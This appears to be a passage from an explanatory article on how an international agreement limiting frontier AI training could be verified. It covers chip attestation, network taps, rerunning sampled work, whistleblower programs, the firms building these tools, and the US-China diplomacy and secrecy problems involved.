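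Attestation could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but inspectors have to trust the chip's manufacturer. At Horinger, American inspectors would have to trust Huawei. Researchers haven't yet worked out how to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches a published design. Owners might also have to replace chips that are too insecure for attestation.

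Network monitoring avoids some of this by tapping the cables between chips. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange corrections to it. A tap that both sides have already examined copies this traffic, and a computer checks whether it matches the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centers, but the strongest versions would need new hardware beside each chip.

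A simpler approach limits the traffic without reading it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and very slow connections to anything outside. Answering users' questions takes little outside traffic because the answers are short, but training takes far more. If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers of two bytes each, one full round of corrections is 2 terabytes. A link capped at one megabyte a second could carry more than 100,000 words each second but would need 23 days for that one round. A cheater could compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so negotiators would have to revise the cap as training methods changed.

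### Running the work again

An inspector can also test a declaration by repeating part of the work. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training and hands over fingerprints of these copies, the code and the data. After receiving them, the inspector chooses some intervals at random. For each interval, a data center that both sides trust starts from the saved copy, runs the declared program and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

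If an operator divides a declared run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them, an inspector who reruns 60 intervals chosen at random has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one false interval. If only ten are false, the chance falls to 46 percent. Rerunning 60 intervals also takes 6 percent of the original computing, which is a lot for a run that used 81,000 chips.

The inspector then adds up the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken. Power meters and other sensors help measure how hard the chips worked overall. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a run above the threshold, the operator passes.

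An operator could beat this check by declaring a deliberately slow program, running a faster version and using the time saved for something else. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast the declared program ought to run, which is a research problem. An operator could also write code and data to fool a partial repeat, so inspectors need tests for that too. Even honest results may not match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. Inspectors have to accept these small differences without making it possible to hide cheating.

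The trusted data center may be the hardest part. It has to handle the code, data and models that companies guard most closely, and both governments have to believe that it leaks none of them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The data center resembles the information barrier that Britain and Norway built for warheads, except that the device behind the barrier is a building full of computers.

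### What people can reveal

Physical inspections could start immediately if the host agreed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. This resembles the work at Votkinsk and has the same limit, because a count doesn't show what goes on inside the machines.

Employees know much more, and a whistleblower program would give them a confidential way to report an undeclared run, with protection from their own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers such programs the most ready of its methods, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about an 87 percent chance that somebody will. With 20 people, the chance is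 about 18 percent. In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, and a government can choose the most loyal employees or threaten their families. Disclosure can also take many years, as when Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, sixteen years after its founding.

The same paper counts six layers of verification altogether, each able in principle to check compliance by itself:

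| Layer | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Trusting the manufacturer and preventing tampering | Basic features on sale; versions that could resist a state need more research |
| Network taps | Interpreting the traffic and protecting the device | Some could fit existing chips; research still needed |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Building a trusted data center and detecting faked workloads | Unsolved technical problems |
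| Whistleblower programs | Loyal accomplices | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | People who lie well | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already possible without the host's consent |

Researchers have only rough estimates of when verification tools will be ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most methods needed years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, record snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could reach. They thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fit existing chips. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. These are expert judgments about systems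 that nobody has tested at full scale against a government trying to cheat, and even if they are right, AI could advance a great deal in five years.

### Who is building the tools

Much of the visible hardware work in 2026 comes from small companies. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its engineers are also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This adversarial test design is useful, although a rack is far smaller than a site like Horinger.

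Lucid Computing, which had fifteen employees, raised $13 million in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Attestable, which makes cryptographic proofs of what a model has computed, raised $30 million in August, according to a brief that DoNews labels as AI-generated. The two companies' one-time investments total $43 million. By comparison, Project Vela spent nearly $20 million a year on seismology in the 1960s, or about $200 million a year in today's money.

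Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a proof system the company developed with researchers from several universities and companies. A provider commits to a particular model and then attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it. Anthropic says such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Under Daley's agreement, they could show that a model in use was the one a country had declared, but not how much computing went into training it.

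Much of the design work on paper has come from nonprofits, including the institute where Scher works and the Safe AI Forum, which brings American and Chinese experts together. Their spending on verification is harder to trace.

There is no public sign that Washington is spending heavily on ways to see into Chinese data centers, although intelligence agencies don't publish their budgets for this. The case for rivalry would predict such spending by now, on the scale of Project Vela. The government's most visible effort has gone into keeping chips away from China. Some people who want to win the race also support verification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both speeding up verification technology and extending the American lead over China.

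The case for joint development fits no better, since none of these devices has a Chinese partner. Much of the money comes from investors who expect to sell to ordinary customers. Lucid sells evidence of where a model ran, which matters to a company that has promised to keep its data in Europe. Attestable's main markets are finance, health care and critical infrastructure. These buyers distrust their suppliers, so they want tools that resist cheating. But a cloud company trying to save money is a much weaker opponent than a state, so a product that satisfies a bank could still be useless for verifying a treaty.

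### A request from the people who would be monitored

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

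The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, but were worried about how the technology was advancing. They argue that no company or country can safely slow down alone, and that the tools for doing it together don't exist. On July 29 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the statement was published, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office backed its request and said it had more than 1,300 signatures.

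Support was uneven. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, thought the wording played down the threat.

The US government bought seismographs in 1959 to monitor another country, but the people now asking for AI verification tools work for companies that the tools would monitor. This could make the tools easier to accept in American data centers, and the engineers know better than any inspector how someone might cheat. But they also have an interest in which rules the tools check and whose hardware becomes the standard. A request to Washington from American companies also gives Beijing little information about what it would have to accept.

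### What the two countries have agreed to do together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* finds verification relatively suitable for joint research. It also examines the risks of such research, which could make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a backdoor in something both sides use. The finding on verification is plausible, because a network tap does little to make a model more capable, and both sides would have to understand the tap anyway before either would allow it.

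In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, but AI verification hardware won't be that simple. However, American and Chinese scientists have more practice working together than American and Soviet scientists did. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign source of coauthors for American AI safety researchers.

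Such cooperation has now produced a paper on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how to organize research that both countries would trust. This is the closest current parallel to the early work of the Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring, although governments appointed that group's members. Shih and colleagues say that practical arrangements still need testing and the involvement of public authorities.

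Joint work on AI verification has some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong urges Chinese, American and other scientists to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project. They could work out how to make independent checks without exposing trade secrets or model weights. Dong also warns that expecting verification to remove politics would be naive.

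*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a more modest plan, "AI safety in parallel", which leaves out verification. Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, while officials and experts exchanged warnings and testing methods. Sheehan argues that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

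Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't expect the United States or China to take the other's word. He thinks each side can learn from detailed conversation whether the other has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful even if it guarantees nothing. He would consider a binding agreement a bonus. Such talks could start right away, but they couldn't detect an undeclared training run, since an official who understands a danger can still conceal a project that increases it.

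The United States and China have reached agreements closer to Sheehan's plan than to Daley's. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, they agreed to hold an AI dialogue, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that only the Chinese side had formally announced it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development in September. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not include chip export controls. The two sides agreed on an incident channel during Xi's visit that month.

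In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of the announced terms includes verification. An incident channel works only if a government chooses to report its own accident. The Shenzhen promise is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rated rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they studied, with limited prospects even after five years of work. The two presidents made no promise about data centers, where the technical prospects for verification are better.

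### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that it can. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's account of how inspections reveal military secrets and on Gallagher's account of how politics determines how much verification is enough. He thinks that in AI, each of these problems makes the other worse.

When a government restricts inspectors' access because it worries about what they will learn, doubt about compliance grows. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and brings back the original worry. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because AI that can find a hidden training run in a mass of records can also extract other secrets from them. A series of harmless-looking chip reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A government also has to consider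 what future AI could learn from data the other side has stored.

If 50 data centers each send one yes-or-no report a week, the other country receives 2,600 answers a year and could learn a lot about how each site works from changes in their pattern. One yearly answer for the whole country would reveal much less, but Horinger could complete a run above the threshold in 36 days, so the answer might arrive long after the model was in use.

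In Coe and Vaynman's model, a more precise sensor does no harm if engineers can separate information about compliance from everything else. Amodo wants its systems to check a narrow set of claims while hiding models, data and unrelated details of the site. Harack and colleagues assumed in designing their proposals that militaries would use AI for secret work, and they still think data center rules can be verified.

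Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, and he cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He calls the wider goal "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. But he says it is still "conjecture" whether this would hold up against a state across a whole treaty.

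Another reply is that rivals already learn a great deal without permission, as Epoch AI did about Horinger. Attestation should count as a loss to a country only to the extent that foreign intelligence would learn something new from the reports. It may learn little about a large site but could learn a great deal about a secret military cluster.

Daley has identified a real danger, but he hasn't shown that it outweighs the gain from better tools. His remedy is for both countries to test what candidate systems detect and what information they leak before either takes a fixed negotiating position. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent, but notes that two decades would be too long for AI.

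### Two secrets that matter already

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

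Although this was a voluntary assessment of an American company with no foreign inspectors, readers had to trust METR for much of it. Anthropic had a credible reason to withhold the evidence, since publishing it might have accelerated the race that its chief executive wants the power to slow. An international inspectorate would face the same problem with far more suspicious readers. It could follow METR's example by letting a trusted group see everything and giving the public only a conclusion, but the United States and China would first have to agree on the group.

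The other secret concerns the mathematics behind attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to find cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, 2026, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

A chip's signed statement is worthless if somebody else can forge the signature. The restricted findings may not affect the signatures in AI chips, but outsiders can't judge whether they do. A Chinese expert examining an American design would have to consider that two American companies, and probably the American government, know more about its weak points than anyone in Beijing.

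Keeping a dangerous flaw quiet until people can repair it is normal practice, so the secrecy is reasonable even though it hurts trust. Gustavus Simmons's linked channels suggest a partial solution in which each country adds a signature method of its own choice, so that a forger would have to break both. Changing the method is easy in software but much harder in chips that have the old one built in.

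### Copies, shrinking thresholds and private owners

Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium because a kilogram of it can't be in two places. The same is true of chips, which is one reason so many proposals focus on them. AI models, however, can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send a copy abroad in about 27 minutes. Copying also makes destruction harder to verify. Inspectors can watch a crew destroy a banned missile, but even if a machine could prove that it had erased its memory, which Amodo's engineers are working on, another machine could still have a copy. As Daley says, an agreement that detects a training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information too late to serve as a warning.

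A computing threshold also becomes outdated faster than a limit on nuclear material. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take a quarter of that, and Horinger could train it in about nine days without having to declare it. Negotiators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more ordinary companies and universities. Models can also gain abilities after training by doing more computation on each question, which a rule about training runs does not cover.

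Governments owned the missiles they limited in the Cold War, but companies own most of the largest AI systems. Daley's agreement would need national laws requiring laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and each has different secrets to protect. A laboratory can also divide its work equally among chips rented from ten providers in several countries, so that each provider sees only a tenth of it. Someone would then have to add up that laboratory's work across competing firms that treat their customer lists as trade secrets.
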